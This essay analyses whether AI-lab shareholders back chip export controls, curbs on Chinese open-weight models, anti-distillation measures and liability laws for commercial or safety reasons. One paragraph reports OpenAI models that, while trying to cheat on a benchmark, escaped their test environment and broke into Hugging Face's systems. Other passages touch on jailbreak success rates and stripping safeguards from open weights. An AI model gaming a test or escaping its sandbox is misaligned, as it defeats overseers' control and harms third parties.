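Nvidia's main argument against the controls is that they push China to build its own chip industry sooner. If China's factories would grow at the same rate either way, the stricter policy leaves the US further ahead in 2030. But if the stricter policy makes them grow fast and the looser one would keep their growth slow, the US lead in 2030 is fivefold under both. The stricter policy would then give the US a larger lead in 2027 but not in 2030. People who expect the decisive years to come before 2030 might still think that worthwhile. Anthropic disputes the premise, pointing out that Beijing was already spending heavily on chips years before the controls began.

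### Who pays

Export controls hurt Chinese developers most directly, because they must get by with fewer chips, worse ones or illegal ones. They also hurt sellers such as Nvidia, which sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from its Hopper range, which includes the H200, to China in its third quarter and has since stopped shipping them, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). At that rate, the sales would have been worth nearly $10 billion a year. US rules aren't responsible for the whole loss, since Beijing also wants its companies to stop relying on US chips.

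Data centres in Southeast Asia and makers of chipmaking equipment also lose Chinese customers. US cloud companies must turn away some Chinese tenants, but the November rule gives them an advantage over local competitors in the five added countries. It exempts US-headquartered companies from the new licence requirement for those countries if they meet reporting conditions.

The cost of chip export controls differs even among people who hold shares in AI companies. A person whose wealth is all in Anthropic loses almost nothing directly. An employee of Google DeepMind owns part of a company that makes chips and rents out computing power, so a strict rule could reduce that company's sales somewhat while also holding back its Chinese competitors.

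### What a US lab gains and loses

Export controls would probably benefit US labs most by weakening their Chinese competitors. In July 2026 the Chinese lab Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that ranked above most of what Anthropic and OpenAI offered, according to *Dario Amodei Says He's Not Against Open Models* (2026). Cheap models of that quality limit what US labs can charge. The size of the short-run gain is less clear, because Anthropic reports that businesses have been slower to adopt Chinese open-weight models than closed ones. If so, relatively few customers could switch to US labs.

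Export controls may also make chips easier for US labs to get. When Nvidia can't sell to China, it can sell more to other buyers, or use the same memory and factory capacity for newer chips. Every US lab would share this benefit. It is probably modest for the H200, which is older than the chips the leading labs now compete to buy.

However, China could retaliate, for example by withholding minerals that chipmakers need, which would raise costs for all US labs. Rhodium expects fear of retaliation to help keep Washington from committing fully to strict controls.

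A lab could also lose sales in China, but Anthropic has largely given those up by choice. In September 2025 it stopped serving companies that are more than half Chinese-owned, wherever they operate. The next month, in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025), its chief executive said the company was "forgoing significant short-term revenue" and that no other frontier lab had a similar restriction. In a February 2026 statement about a dispute with the Pentagon, he put the amount at several hundred million dollars. If that means $300 million a year, it was about 4% of Anthropic's annualized revenue of $7 billion in October 2025.

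The refusal is better evidence of sincerity than a policy paper because it cost the company money. But it also had a commercial benefit, since a Chinese lab with access to Claude could use it to build a competing model.

### What the companies have asked for

Anthropic has campaigned for the controls more consistently than the other large labs. Its *2028* paper asks the government to stop smuggling and remote access, close gaps in the equipment rules, punish distillation by Chinese labs, and promote exports of US AI. These measures would all help Anthropic commercially and cost it little.

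Amodei went further in September 2026 in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay proposing a general slowdown in AI development. Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that he also used the essay to urge the US government not to let China buy advanced chips or the machines that make them. Amodei warned that a Chinese lead would gravely endanger the US and the world, and predicted that the right measures would widen America's lead over the following three to five years. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, he supported cooperation with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls".

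OpenAI's position has been less consistent. In its March 2025 submission to the White House on AI policy, it proposed export tiers that would shut China out of US AI. That August, Sam Altman told reporters his instinct was that export controls don't work.

Microsoft's best-known objection was to the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era plan to limit chip exports to much of the world besides China. Its president, Brad Smith, wrote in February 2025 that the rule would drive customers in places such as India and Switzerland towards Chinese suppliers. Microsoft builds data centres in many countries, so the limits would have hurt its own business. BIS never enforced the rule and formally withdrew it in November 2026.

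Nvidia has opposed the controls most strongly. Jensen Huang, its chief executive until November 2026, called them a failure in May 2025. According to Rhodium, opponents of the controls are betting that China will remain dependent on US chips if it can buy them.

Nvidia and Microsoft both opposed rules that would have reduced their sales, which makes it more plausible that self-interest influences Anthropic's position too. But OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, questioned whether the controls work, which is evidence against this. OpenAI keeps its best models closed and competes with the same Chinese labs, so it stands to gain from the controls in much the same way as Anthropic.

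### The security case

Anthropic's argument for the controls begins with the claim that advanced AI will soon give governments great military and police power. Models that find software vulnerabilities can help a state attack its enemies' infrastructure, and automated surveillance can replace many of the people a dictatorship needs to watch its citizens. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that democracies need to remain able to defend themselves, but asks how a small advantage in AI models would become military dominance, since factories, energy, alliances and logistics also matter in a war.

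Anthropic then argues that the Chinese government would use this power worse than democracies would, and cites its surveillance and repression in Xinjiang. It adds that Chinese labs are less careful. Only three of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. In US government tests, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, compared with 8% for US models. These figures support the claim that Chinese models have weaker safeguards, but they are little evidence of how a government would behave if it were ahead.

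The next claim is that chips are the main constraint on Chinese labs, so tighter controls would put the US 12 to 24 months ahead by 2028. Executives at Chinese labs have publicly said they are short of chips, which is fairly good evidence because the admission does not obviously make them look good. The size of the resulting lead is much more speculative. Amodei's critics also doubt the timing. ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* accuses Anthropic of treating its beliefs about the race as religious doctrine, and objects to a two-year window that keeps shifting. Anthropic's statements do vary on this, since the May paper treated 2028 as the critical date and the September essay referred to the next three to five years.

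Finally, Anthropic claims that a long lead over China would make AI development safer. When competitors are only a few months behind, a lab that delays a release to test it risks losing customers, and a government that regulates its labs risks letting another country overtake them. A long lead would give both more time. Anthropic also thinks that China would negotiate more seriously about safety if it were further behind.

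This step is the weakest because slowing China does nothing about competition between US labs. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would still have reason to rush releases to keep up with one another, even if every Chinese lab were two years behind. A lead over China would give them time to be cautious, but something else, such as a law or an agreement among the labs, would have to make them use it that way. Amodei's wider plan does include limits on the pace of development in democratic countries. Bauschard questions why the US government would still control AI if it became powerful enough to outweigh every other source of national strength. China might also respond dangerously to the prospect of an overwhelming US advantage.

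### The charge of commercial motive

Critics in both countries have accused Amodei of presenting business interests as safety concerns. In the US, Karpf points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for a slower pace. Karpf supports regulation and accepts that Amodei's worry may be genuine, but doesn't want the industry to regulate itself. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya said that Amodei's proposals would concentrate power in Anthropic.

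Chinese state media make a stronger accusation. A Global Times article, which the Communist Party's main newspaper republished as *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), quotes several Chinese experts. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University argues that Chinese open-weight models threaten Anthropic on cost and performance, and that Amodei wants restrictions to protect his company. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher who once worked with Amodei, says that calling AI decisive for national security makes a lab look like "strategic infrastructure", which raises barriers to competitors and increases the lab's valuation.

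Beijing wants the controls lifted, so its newspapers have a clear motive to discredit anyone who defends the controls. Xiao's account of the competition is nevertheless accurate, and an American shareholder could make the same calculation. But the article gives no evidence that this calculation caused Amodei's view. The timing of the listing is weak evidence, because he was arguing for chip controls well before it. Amodei has also held a stake since he co-founded the company, so there is no earlier period without shares to compare.

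### Why support for the controls proves little

Support for a rule is evidence about motive only if one motive makes it more likely than the other does. In Bayesian terms,

odds of self-interest after seeing support = odds before × (chance of support from self-interest ÷ chance of support from belief)

Suppose that 90% of lab shareholders who follow their financial interest would support chip controls, as would 85% of those who follow sincere beliefs about safety. Someone who thinks the two motives are equally likely, and then learns that a shareholder supports the controls, should raise the probability of self-interest from 50% to only about 51%. The percentages are invented, but any two that are close to each other give much the same result.

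Many people whose wealth doesn't depend on lab shares also support the controls. The Biden administration introduced them in October 2022, before ChatGPT was released or Anthropic had sold a product. Amodei names the Republican senators Tom Cotton and Josh Hawley as allies on chip sales. According to *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury, under Scott Bessent, and the National Security Council wrote and directed the November rule. The House of Representatives passed an earlier bill on remote access by 369 votes to 22, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*. Concern about national security is clearly enough to lead people without shares to support the controls, but that doesn't rule out self-interest among shareholders.

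A donor's positions on other policies would be better evidence of motive than support for chip controls alone. A donor who wants a lead over China because it gives labs time for safety work should also want rules that make US labs use the time that way, even if those rules reduce the value of the donor's shares. Such a donor might also be willing to relax the controls in return for limits on dangerous AI that China accepted and inspectors could verify. A donor who mainly wanted to protect a lab from Chinese competition would have much less reason to support either policy.

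## Limits on open-weight models and on Chinese developers

A ban on using Chinese AI models in the United States would protect US labs more directly than chip controls, because it would remove some of their cheapest competitors from their home market. The Trump administration considered such a ban in July 2026, and Anthropic publicly opposed it. Anthropic's opposition is evidence against the claim that lab shareholders favour rules that bind competitors, at least for the founders who run the company. But Anthropic also supported three other measures that would burden many of the same competitors.

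### The dispute of July 2026

Moonshot released its open-weight model Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. According to DW, the model rivalled Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on key benchmarks at a fraction of the cost. The technology specialist Alvin Graylin told DW that for 98% of customers, a difference of one or two per cent wasn't worth paying 10 to 20 times more.

The day before K3 appeared, Albergotti (2026), in *Washington confronts China's open-source models*, described weeks of rumours about a White House move on Chinese models. On 20 July, Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported that the government might ban the most advanced Chinese models, and that a ban "could lock in dominance by OpenAI and Anthropic". The news site The Decoder, citing the New York Times, listed other options that officials considered, including sanctions, a trade blacklist and a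 ban on US cloud companies doing business with the Chinese labs.

Officials also accused Chinese labs of copying US models. MeriTalk reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 21 July that the government was finding watermarks of US models in many Chinese ones and could impose sanctions for theft. The next day, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that Moonshot had distilled Fable to develop K3, according to Asia Times.

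Startups were the first to organise against a ban on Chinese open-weight models. Constantin (2026), in *Startups urge Trump not to ban Chinese open-weight AI*, reports that nearly 200 of them wrote to the president and two senior officials on 22 July. They warned that a ban would kill hundreds of startups and hand the market to Anthropic and OpenAI, and they asked for targeted safeguards instead.

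Two days later a group of larger companies, led by Nvidia and Microsoft according to Fortune (2026), published their own letter. In Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), they asked policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models" and defended distillation as a common technique. The 25 initial signatories did not include OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, which The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* described as the companies that would gain most from a crackdown.

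OpenAI soon signed, but TechRadar noticed that Google had not. Google had joined by the end of the weekend. In *Open letters about AI development*, Willison (2026) later counted 235 signatories, but Anthropic never signed. Critics including the White House adviser David Sacks accused Anthropic of using safety concerns to defend its business model, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. Amodei published a reply on the evening of 27 July.

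### What Anthropic rejected and what it supported

In the reply, which Anthropic published, Amodei wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. He called models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He also rejected the narrower proposal to stop US businesses from using Chinese models, because criminals and terrorists are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses. He added that such a ban "would protect US AI companies from competition", but that this had never been his goal.

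His main fear was the one behind his support for chip controls, that an authoritarian government would overtake the United States in AI. It wouldn't matter whether the government published the model. The most dangerous one might be trained in secret for the Chinese army. His second fear was that people would misuse powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks. To reduce these dangers, he supported three measures:

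- tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment
- action against "industrial-scale distillation"
- mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, whether open or closed and wherever their developers are based.

The ban and the three measures would affect Anthropic's business in different ways.

| Measure | Who would bear most of the cost | Likely effect on Anthropic's profits | Amodei's position |
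|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on US businesses using Chinese models | Chinese labs and their US customers | Gain, of uncertain size | Against |
| Chip controls | Chinese labs and chip sellers | Gain | For |
| Action against distillation | Labs that copy US models | Gain | For |
| Tests for all capable models | Developers of the most capable models, perhaps open-weight ones most | Direct cost, possibly outweighed by the effect on competitors | For |

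A company that cared only about profit would have had some reason to support all four, so Amodei's opposition to the ban counts somewhat in his favour. However, Anthropic gave up little by opposing it. By 27 July most of the industry had publicly opposed the ban, and supporting it would have confirmed what critics were saying just as the company was preparing to sell shares to the public.

The ban might also have helped Anthropic less than the startups feared. At Graylin's ratio, a business that spends $100,000 a year on K3 would have to spend at least $1 million for the same work with Claude. Many businesses would probably switch to a US open-weight model instead, such as Nvidia's Nemotron, or use Claude only for their hardest tasks. But even a few customers that moved all their work to Claude could be valuable, because each would spend at least ten times what it had spent on K3. A ban would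 also ease the pressure to lower prices. In *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (Forlini, 2026), Michele Catasta, president of the coding company Replit, says Chinese models could supply "some price pressure", which he welcomes.

### Why equal tests may cost open-weight developers more

A mandatory test may be harder to pass for developers that publish their weights, even though it looks neutral because it would apply to both Claude and Kimi.

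Suppose two labs train identical models, each able to give serious help with a cyberattack. One lab keeps its model on its own servers and adds filters that stop 99% of dangerous requests. It can also watch for suspicious customers, close their accounts and improve the filters when someone gets round them. A tester could reasonably judge the whole system, including the filters. The other lab publishes its model. Users can then remove the safeguards, which takes a few thousand dollars of computing power according to the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), so a careful tester has to assume that every dangerous request will succeed. The closed model might therefore pass a test that the open one fails.

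Mistakes are also harder to correct after an open-weight release. Forlini reports that in June 2026 the government effectively forced Anthropic to take Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market over security concerns. Anthropic could comply because the models ran on computers that it or its partners controlled, but Moonshot cannot recall K3 from everyone who has downloaded it. A regulator might therefore require a larger safety margin before allowing an open release. An open-weight lab that fell short might have to retrain its model, whereas a closed lab could add another filter.

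So a testing duty could bind Anthropic's open-weight competitors more than Anthropic itself, while costing OpenAI and Google about as much as it costs Anthropic. The extra burden on open-weight developers has a legitimate reason, because the facts that create it also make a dangerous open model more dangerous than a closed one. A sincere regulator and a self-interested Anthropic shareholder could therefore want exactly the same test.

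It is also unclear how much the rule would burden Chinese developers. A US law could easily bind American open-weight developers such as Meta and Nvidia, but a Chinese lab could ignore it and publish its weights on a foreign website. Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global to be effective, and thinks China might cooperate on preventing AI-designed biological weapons because that is in its own interest. Without China's cooperation, the rule could put American open-weight models at a disadvantage to Chinese ones. That would do little to protect Anthropic from the competitors it worries about most.

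Testing would not necessarily amount to a hidden ban. British and American government testers found K3's cyber abilities significantly below those of other frontier models, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026), so K3 might well have passed a test of cyber abilities alone. Amodei also wants to exempt less capable models, including those from startups and universities, and he cites research by Anthropic and AE Studio on training methods that might make open-weight models safer. If those methods work, they would reduce the burden on Anthropic's open-weight competitors, so the research is some evidence that Anthropic does not want that burden to be heavy.

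### The critics' case and the safety reply

Mike Masnick, a writer on technology policy, was not persuaded by Amodei's distinction between a ban and his three measures. In *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (2026), he argues that Anthropic wants to ban everything that makes open-weight models good. His argument has some merit. A ban on US use would leave Chinese labs free to sell everywhere else, while chip controls and action against distillation could make their models worse in every market. If both measures worked, Anthropic would have less need for a ban.

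Masnick compares open-weight models to Linux, the free operating system that runs much of the internet. Developers may use closed models for their hardest work and build most other things on open ones, so US restrictions could leave the world building on Chinese technology. The industry letter adds that a handful of closed models would create single points of failure and leave customers dependent on a few suppliers.

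The letter's signatories also argue that defenders need open models, and an incident that month supported their argument. OpenAI models that were trying to cheat on a benchmark escaped from their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack, commercial closed models refused to help on security grounds, so the company ran open models on its own computers. The episode, described in Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026), also shows that a developer can lose control of a closed model.

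Amodei replied that broad access might help attackers at least as much as defenders. He was most worried about biology. A capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, but developing and distributing a vaccine takes years even in the best case. The Hugging Face incident has little bearing on this, because a company can repair its software much faster than a country can vaccinate its population.

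Evidence from later in 2026 also made the cyber risk look more serious. The House Homeland Security Committee cites a US lab's finding that the newest open-weight model from the Chinese developer Zhipu could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The lab was reporting on a competitor, but the government's standards institute, NIST, also rated Zhipu's model the most capable open-weight model for cyber work so far. The committee adds that attackers breached several large South Korean financial institutions in the autumn with a Chinese open-source hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model.

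These findings support testing for dangerous capabilities much more than they support a general ban on open weights, which would also remove models that pose little danger. Amodei and many of his critics agree on this more than one would expect from the argument over the letter.

### Distillation

To distil a model, a developer sends it many prompts, records the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. Because the new model learns from good examples, this takes much less computing power than training an equally good model from scratch. This is why Amodei regards distillation as a way round the chip controls.

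Distillation is also an ordinary part of AI research. Labs use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models, and the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI used it to develop its open model Olmo 3, according to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank. CNAS reserves the term "adversarial distillation" for large-scale extraction through unauthorised access, on behalf of a foreign adversary or entities it controls. Fedasiuk (2026), in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, similarly distinguishes distillation from the fraud some developers use to obtain a model's answers.

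Anthropic has made most of the best-known accusations of distillation against Chinese labs. On 23 February 2026 it accused three of them, including DeepSeek, according to a Chinese account from Fudan University. It attributed more than 3.4 million exchanges to Moonshot and said they came through hundreds of fake accounts. In June it told a Senate committee that Alibaba had carried out the largest known distillation attack against it. OpenAI has documented similar activity.

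Outsiders can't easily verify such claims. If Moonshot used 500 accounts, each would have had about 6,800 exchanges with Claude, which might look much like a busy business customer's usage. O'Brien, reporting for the Associated Press, also notes that it is hard to separate illicit distillation from the vast volume of legitimate requests. Fedasiuk points out that the evidence has so far come from the accusing labs' own investigations, and wants a government centre or another independent body to be able to check it.

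The claim about Fable and K3 is more doubtful than the earlier ones. Masnick reports that several people he spoke to couldn't see how Moonshot had done it, since Fable 5 had been available only briefly before K3 came out. According to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, China's commerce ministry flatly denied that Chinese companies had distilled US models, while arguing that distillation is widespread in both countries. The ministry has an obvious interest in denying the accusation, as Anthropic does in making it.

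Distillation may also explain less of China's progress than the US labs suggest. Fedasiuk attributes DeepSeek's January 2025 efficiency breakthrough mainly to a change in its own training method, and expects that stopping distillation attacks would slow Chinese progress but not end it. If he is right, these measures would be worth less to Anthropic's shareholders than Amodei's account implies.

In April 2026 a House committee advanced a bill to assess distillation attacks, publish a list of those responsible and authorise sanctions, as Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* explains. Kratsios issued a memo on the subject the next day, and Anthropic's head of public policy welcomed it in the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology*. Fedasiuk favours sanctions for labs that commit fraud, a duty on AI services to disclose which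 models they use, and public support for US open-weight models.

| Remedy | Who would bear the cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter checks by the labs themselves | The labs and their legitimate customers | Determined copiers can go through resellers |
| Sanctions for fraud | Accused Chinese labs, and US firms that work with them | Cannot recall models already released |
| Duty to disclose the use of Chinese models | US firms that build on them | Firms that care mostly about price may carry on |
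| General ban on distillation | Every developer that learns from a stronger model | Practically impossible to enforce |
| Public support for US open-weight models | Taxpayers, and closed labs that face new competitors | Expensive |

A general ban on distillation would help the leading labs most, because it would hurt nearly everyone trying to catch up with them. Fedasiuk warns that it would protect two or three labs and harm every other developer. Amodei agreed with the industry letter that targeted legal and commercial rules should deal with distillation, and he didn't ask for a general ban, so the disagreement is mostly about which distillation to restrict.

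Sanctions for proven fraud still bind rivals, but support for them is weak evidence about motive. A lab that finds hundreds of fake accounts copying its product has been wronged, and almost any company would complain. Critics call Anthropic hypocritical because it trained its own models on pirated books and paid $1.5 billion to settle the resulting lawsuit. That may weaken its moral position, but it doesn't show whether sanctions would be good policy.

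Anthropic has to do some of the work of preventing distillation in any case. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that the company introduced new defences in October 2026, including a limit on customers' ability to edit earlier parts of a conversation. By then, the US government had not blacklisted any Chinese open-weight lab over distillation.

### Do positions follow products?

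If business interests determined companies' positions, those that profit from open models should have signed the industry letter and those that sell only closed models should have refused.

| Company | Main source of income | Had it released open weights by mid-2026? | Industry letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Chips | Yes | Led it |
| Microsoft | Software and cloud computing | Yes | Led it |
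| Meta | Advertising | Yes | Signed at the start |
| Google | Advertising and cloud computing | Yes | Signed late |
| OpenAI | Access to closed models | Yes | Signed late |
| Anthropic | Access to closed models | No | Did not sign |

The companies' positions on the letter fit their commercial interests well. Nvidia can sell chips to anyone who runs a model, and the two leading closed-model companies that eventually signed had also released open models. But only one company in the table has no open-weight models, and that choice may reflect its beliefs. A lab that thinks powerful open models are dangerous would neither release them nor sign a letter praising their safety. Amodei said he disagreed with the letter because of its claim about safety.

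OpenAI is a more informative case because its products changed. By March 2025, it had not published the weights of a major language model since 2019. That month it told the White House that DeepSeek was state-controlled, and compared the risk of relying on DeepSeek's models to the risk of using Huawei equipment. It proposed that countries wanting the best access to US AI technology should ban Chinese models that violated privacy or created security risks. A spokesperson later said that the company didn't want to restrict people's use of DeepSeek, and that the proposal concerned the conditions on which other countries' data centres could get US chips. OpenAI released two open-weight models that August and signed the letter a year later.

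We would expect this order of events if positions follow products, though other explanations are possible. Sam Altman said in January 2025, before OpenAI made its proposals about Chinese models, that the company needed a different approach to open source. The 2025 proposals were also about Chinese technology, while the letter defended open weights in general. And OpenAI may have feared government control more than Chinese competition. Forlini notes that the company had to work closely with officials before releasing its GPT-5.6 Sol model in June 2026, and a government that could ban Moonshot's models might be quicker to interfere with OpenAI's.

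A company also gives up very little by signing. OpenAI and Google added their signatures only after journalists noticed they were missing, and The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open-weight risk stance* mentions reports that OpenAI was still lobbying against open weights. If those reports are true, OpenAI's signature is weak evidence of the policy it favours.

Amazon and Google, two of Anthropic's biggest shareholders, also signed the letter. Both would gain if Anthropic's share price rose, but they also rent out computers on which customers run open models. Their signatures suggest that a stake in a lab need not determine an investor's position when the investor has other large interests.

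Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, was less direct. He told journalists on 23 July that "having more models is a good thing", according to Forlini, but did not quite say that he opposed the ban. He and Amodei are both lab-equity donors, and neither argued for the ban, although it might have helped his firm. But both were speaking for their companies.

### The House chairs' report and later proposals

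After the industry protested, the administration turned to making US models more competitive, The Decoder reported. In August the administration completed a voluntary framework for testing advanced models before release. The framework explicitly does not restrict open models after release, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). A bill that advanced in Congress in September would promote US open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones (The Star, *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race*, 2026).

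On 20 November 2026 two Republican committee chairs, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, published the results of an investigation into US companies' use of Chinese models. They had questioned Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the maker of the coding tool Cursor. Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that they found companies of all sizes adopting Chinese models because they were cheap, easy to customise and good enough. The chairs feared a repeat of Huawei, whose equipment became common in rural US phone networks before Congress set up a $5 billion programme to replace it.

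They made 12 recommendations, which would spread the costs quite widely:

- Bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. Contractors and infrastructure operators would have to find replacements.
- Record which AI models a product contains, in an "AI bill of materials". Software companies would have to keep these records.
- Evaluate Chinese models systematically, mostly at the government's expense.
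- Build an American open-weight alternative. This would give Anthropic and OpenAI a new competitor with government support.

The last recommendation makes it hard to read the report as a plan to protect closed labs. The House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) says the investigators wanted to know whether US strategy forces companies to choose between expensive American models and cheap Chinese ones. A contractor that had to give up Alibaba's Qwen would probably look first for another cheap open model, so Nvidia or Meta might gain more than Anthropic. An Anthropic shareholder who followed only financial interest would support the restrictions but hope that Congress never funded the alternative, while someone mainly worried about dependence on China would want both the restrictions and the funding.

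According to AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), a Reuters story, the administration was considering a milder approach. Officials had discussed making companies disclose on their websites any use of Chinese models. This would discourage companies from using them without a new ban that might anger industry or Beijing. Airbnb said that it relied overwhelmingly on US models and ran its few Chinese ones through American providers. The government had also used a Chinese model to help the public search proposed federal regulations. As of that report, US officials had not restricted or punished any Chinese AI company over its open-weight models.

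*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that congressional leaders moved in early December to tighten chip controls by attaching three export bills to the annual defence bill.

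## Liability for harm caused by AI models

Liability rules determine who pays when an AI model causes harm. Critics of donors with shares in AI labs treat liability as the standard example of a rule that binds the donors' own firms, because the labs pay the damages. Yet in 2024 more than 100 current and former employees of AI companies publicly supported a California bill that would have made their own firms liable for catastrophes.

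### How the rules change a lab's costs

Under negligence, a victim must show that the lab failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. Under strict liability, the lab pays for harm it caused even if it was careful. US courts already apply strict liability to some very dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives. A safe harbour protects a lab from liability if the lab takes certain steps, such as publishing a safety plan. A liability cap limits the total a lab can owe, as the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 does for US nuclear power companies.

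A lab can estimate what each rule will cost it:

expected cost = spending on precautions + (chance of harm × chance that the lab must pay × amount it pays)

Suppose a model has a 0.1% chance each year of causing $20 billion of damage, and an extra precaution costing the lab $5 million a year would halve that chance. The precaution would prevent an average of $10 million of harm a year, so society as a whole would be better off if the lab took it.

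| Rule | Lab's yearly cost without the precaution | Lab's yearly cost with it | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | $20m | $15m | Take it |
| Negligence, if courts expect the precaution | $20m | $5m | Take it |
| Safe harbour for publishing a plan that costs $1m | $1m | $6m | Skip it |
| Strict liability with a $1bn cap | $1m | $5.5m | Skip it |

Negligence and strict liability both lead the lab to take the precaution, but a negligence rule costs the lab a third as much because victims bear the remaining risk. Under the safe harbour or the cap, the precaution costs the lab more than it saves. The cap would have to be at least $10 billion for the precaution to pay for itself.

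### When liability is self-binding

A lab with more users has more chances to cause harm, so the damages it can expect to pay should rise roughly in line with its sales. The labs with the most capable models probably also face the greatest risk that someone will use one in a biological attack. A Chinese developer with no assets in the United States can largely ignore an American court judgment. For a shareholder in Anthropic or OpenAI, stricter liability is therefore probably a rule that binds their own firm, and it may help Chinese competitors.

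Differences in wealth complicate this. A firm with $1 billion can't pay $20 billion in damages. It would pay what it has and close, so bankruptcy in effect caps its liability. Economists call such a firm judgment-proof. In the example above, it would skip the precaution even under strict liability. Anthropic would have to pay the full $20 billion but would survive, because that is only about 1.3% of what the company was worth at its listing.

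Compulsory insurance could turn liability into a rule that binds a large lab's competitors more than the lab itself. A rich lab can set money aside or negotiate with insurers, but a startup may find nobody willing to cover a rare catastrophe at a price it can afford. Legal fees are another fixed cost that large firms can bear more easily. A shareholder's support for a liability law is better evidence of sincerity if payments under the law would grow with a model's use than if the law would mainly keep small firms out.

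How much a donor expects strict liability to cost a lab also depends on how dangerous they think AI is. If the yearly chance of disaster is 0.1%, the rule costs the lab an average of $20 million a year, which Anthropic's shareholders would hardly notice, but at 2% it costs $400 million. Donors who think AI is very dangerous have the strongest reason to want liability, but they should also expect it to reduce the value of their shares the most.

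### California's SB 1047

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It would have been the first US law to make companies that build large AI models test them for safety, according to Fortune (2024). The final version covered models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train and cost over $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan and take reasonable care to avoid "critical harms". These included mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage, from causes such as biological weapons or cyberattacks on infrastructure.

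California's attorney general would have enforced the bill, according to a State Assembly committee analysis. The bill gave victims no new right to sue. If a violation caused serious harm, the attorney general could have sought damages, plus a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training. A lab that had spent $100 million on computing would have faced a first penalty of at most $10 million. The damages could have been far larger, and victims might have cited the bill's standard of care in their own negligence suits.

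Anthropic asked for major changes to the bill in July 2024. It wanted the state to hold developers responsible for catastrophes that occurred, rather than enforce detailed standards before any harm. It also wanted courts to consider the quality of a developer's safety plan when deciding whether the developer was to blame, and it opposed creating a new state agency. Legislators accepted much of this. On 21 August, Dario Amodei wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits now probably outweighed its costs, although he was not certain. OpenAI opposed the bill the same day, arguing that it would slow innovation and drive talent out of California, and that the federal government should regulate the most powerful models.

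Some safety advocates accused Anthropic of weakening the bill. The changes reduced the company's likely short-term costs by limiting what the state could do before a disaster. But they left it exposed to damages after one, and a company mainly trying to avoid liability would have had more reason to oppose that part of the bill.

The legislature passed the bill at the end of August. On 9 September, current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI published a letter urging Newsom to sign it. They argued that powerful models might soon pose severe risks and that companies could feasibly test for these risks and install safeguards. Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September, objecting that it singled out the largest and most expensive models when smaller ones might be just as dangerous in some settings.

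### What the employees risked

The letter is the clearest known case of people with lab shares supporting a rule on their own firms. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, so signatories who still worked there were publicly contradicting their employers. Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, had also endorsed the bill in August. He was in a legal dispute with OpenAI at the time, but the bill would have bound his own company too.

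How much the signatories risked depends on where they worked. The value of Google and Meta shares depends mostly on advertising, so the bill could hardly have affected it. Anthropic employees signed after their chief executive had written favourably about the bill, and they might have expected it to burden Meta, with its open-weight models, more than Anthropic. The signatures of OpenAI staff are the most informative, because their wealth was often held in a single lab that opposed the bill. Some signatories had already left their companies and may have sold their shares. Signing a letter also costs no money. The signatories were a tiny, self-selected part of the companies' workforce.

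### New bills and lawsuits since 2025

After the veto, Wiener wrote a milder bill, SB 53, which became law in September 2025. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws. In all three states, only the attorney general can enforce the law, and it gives victims no right to sue, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

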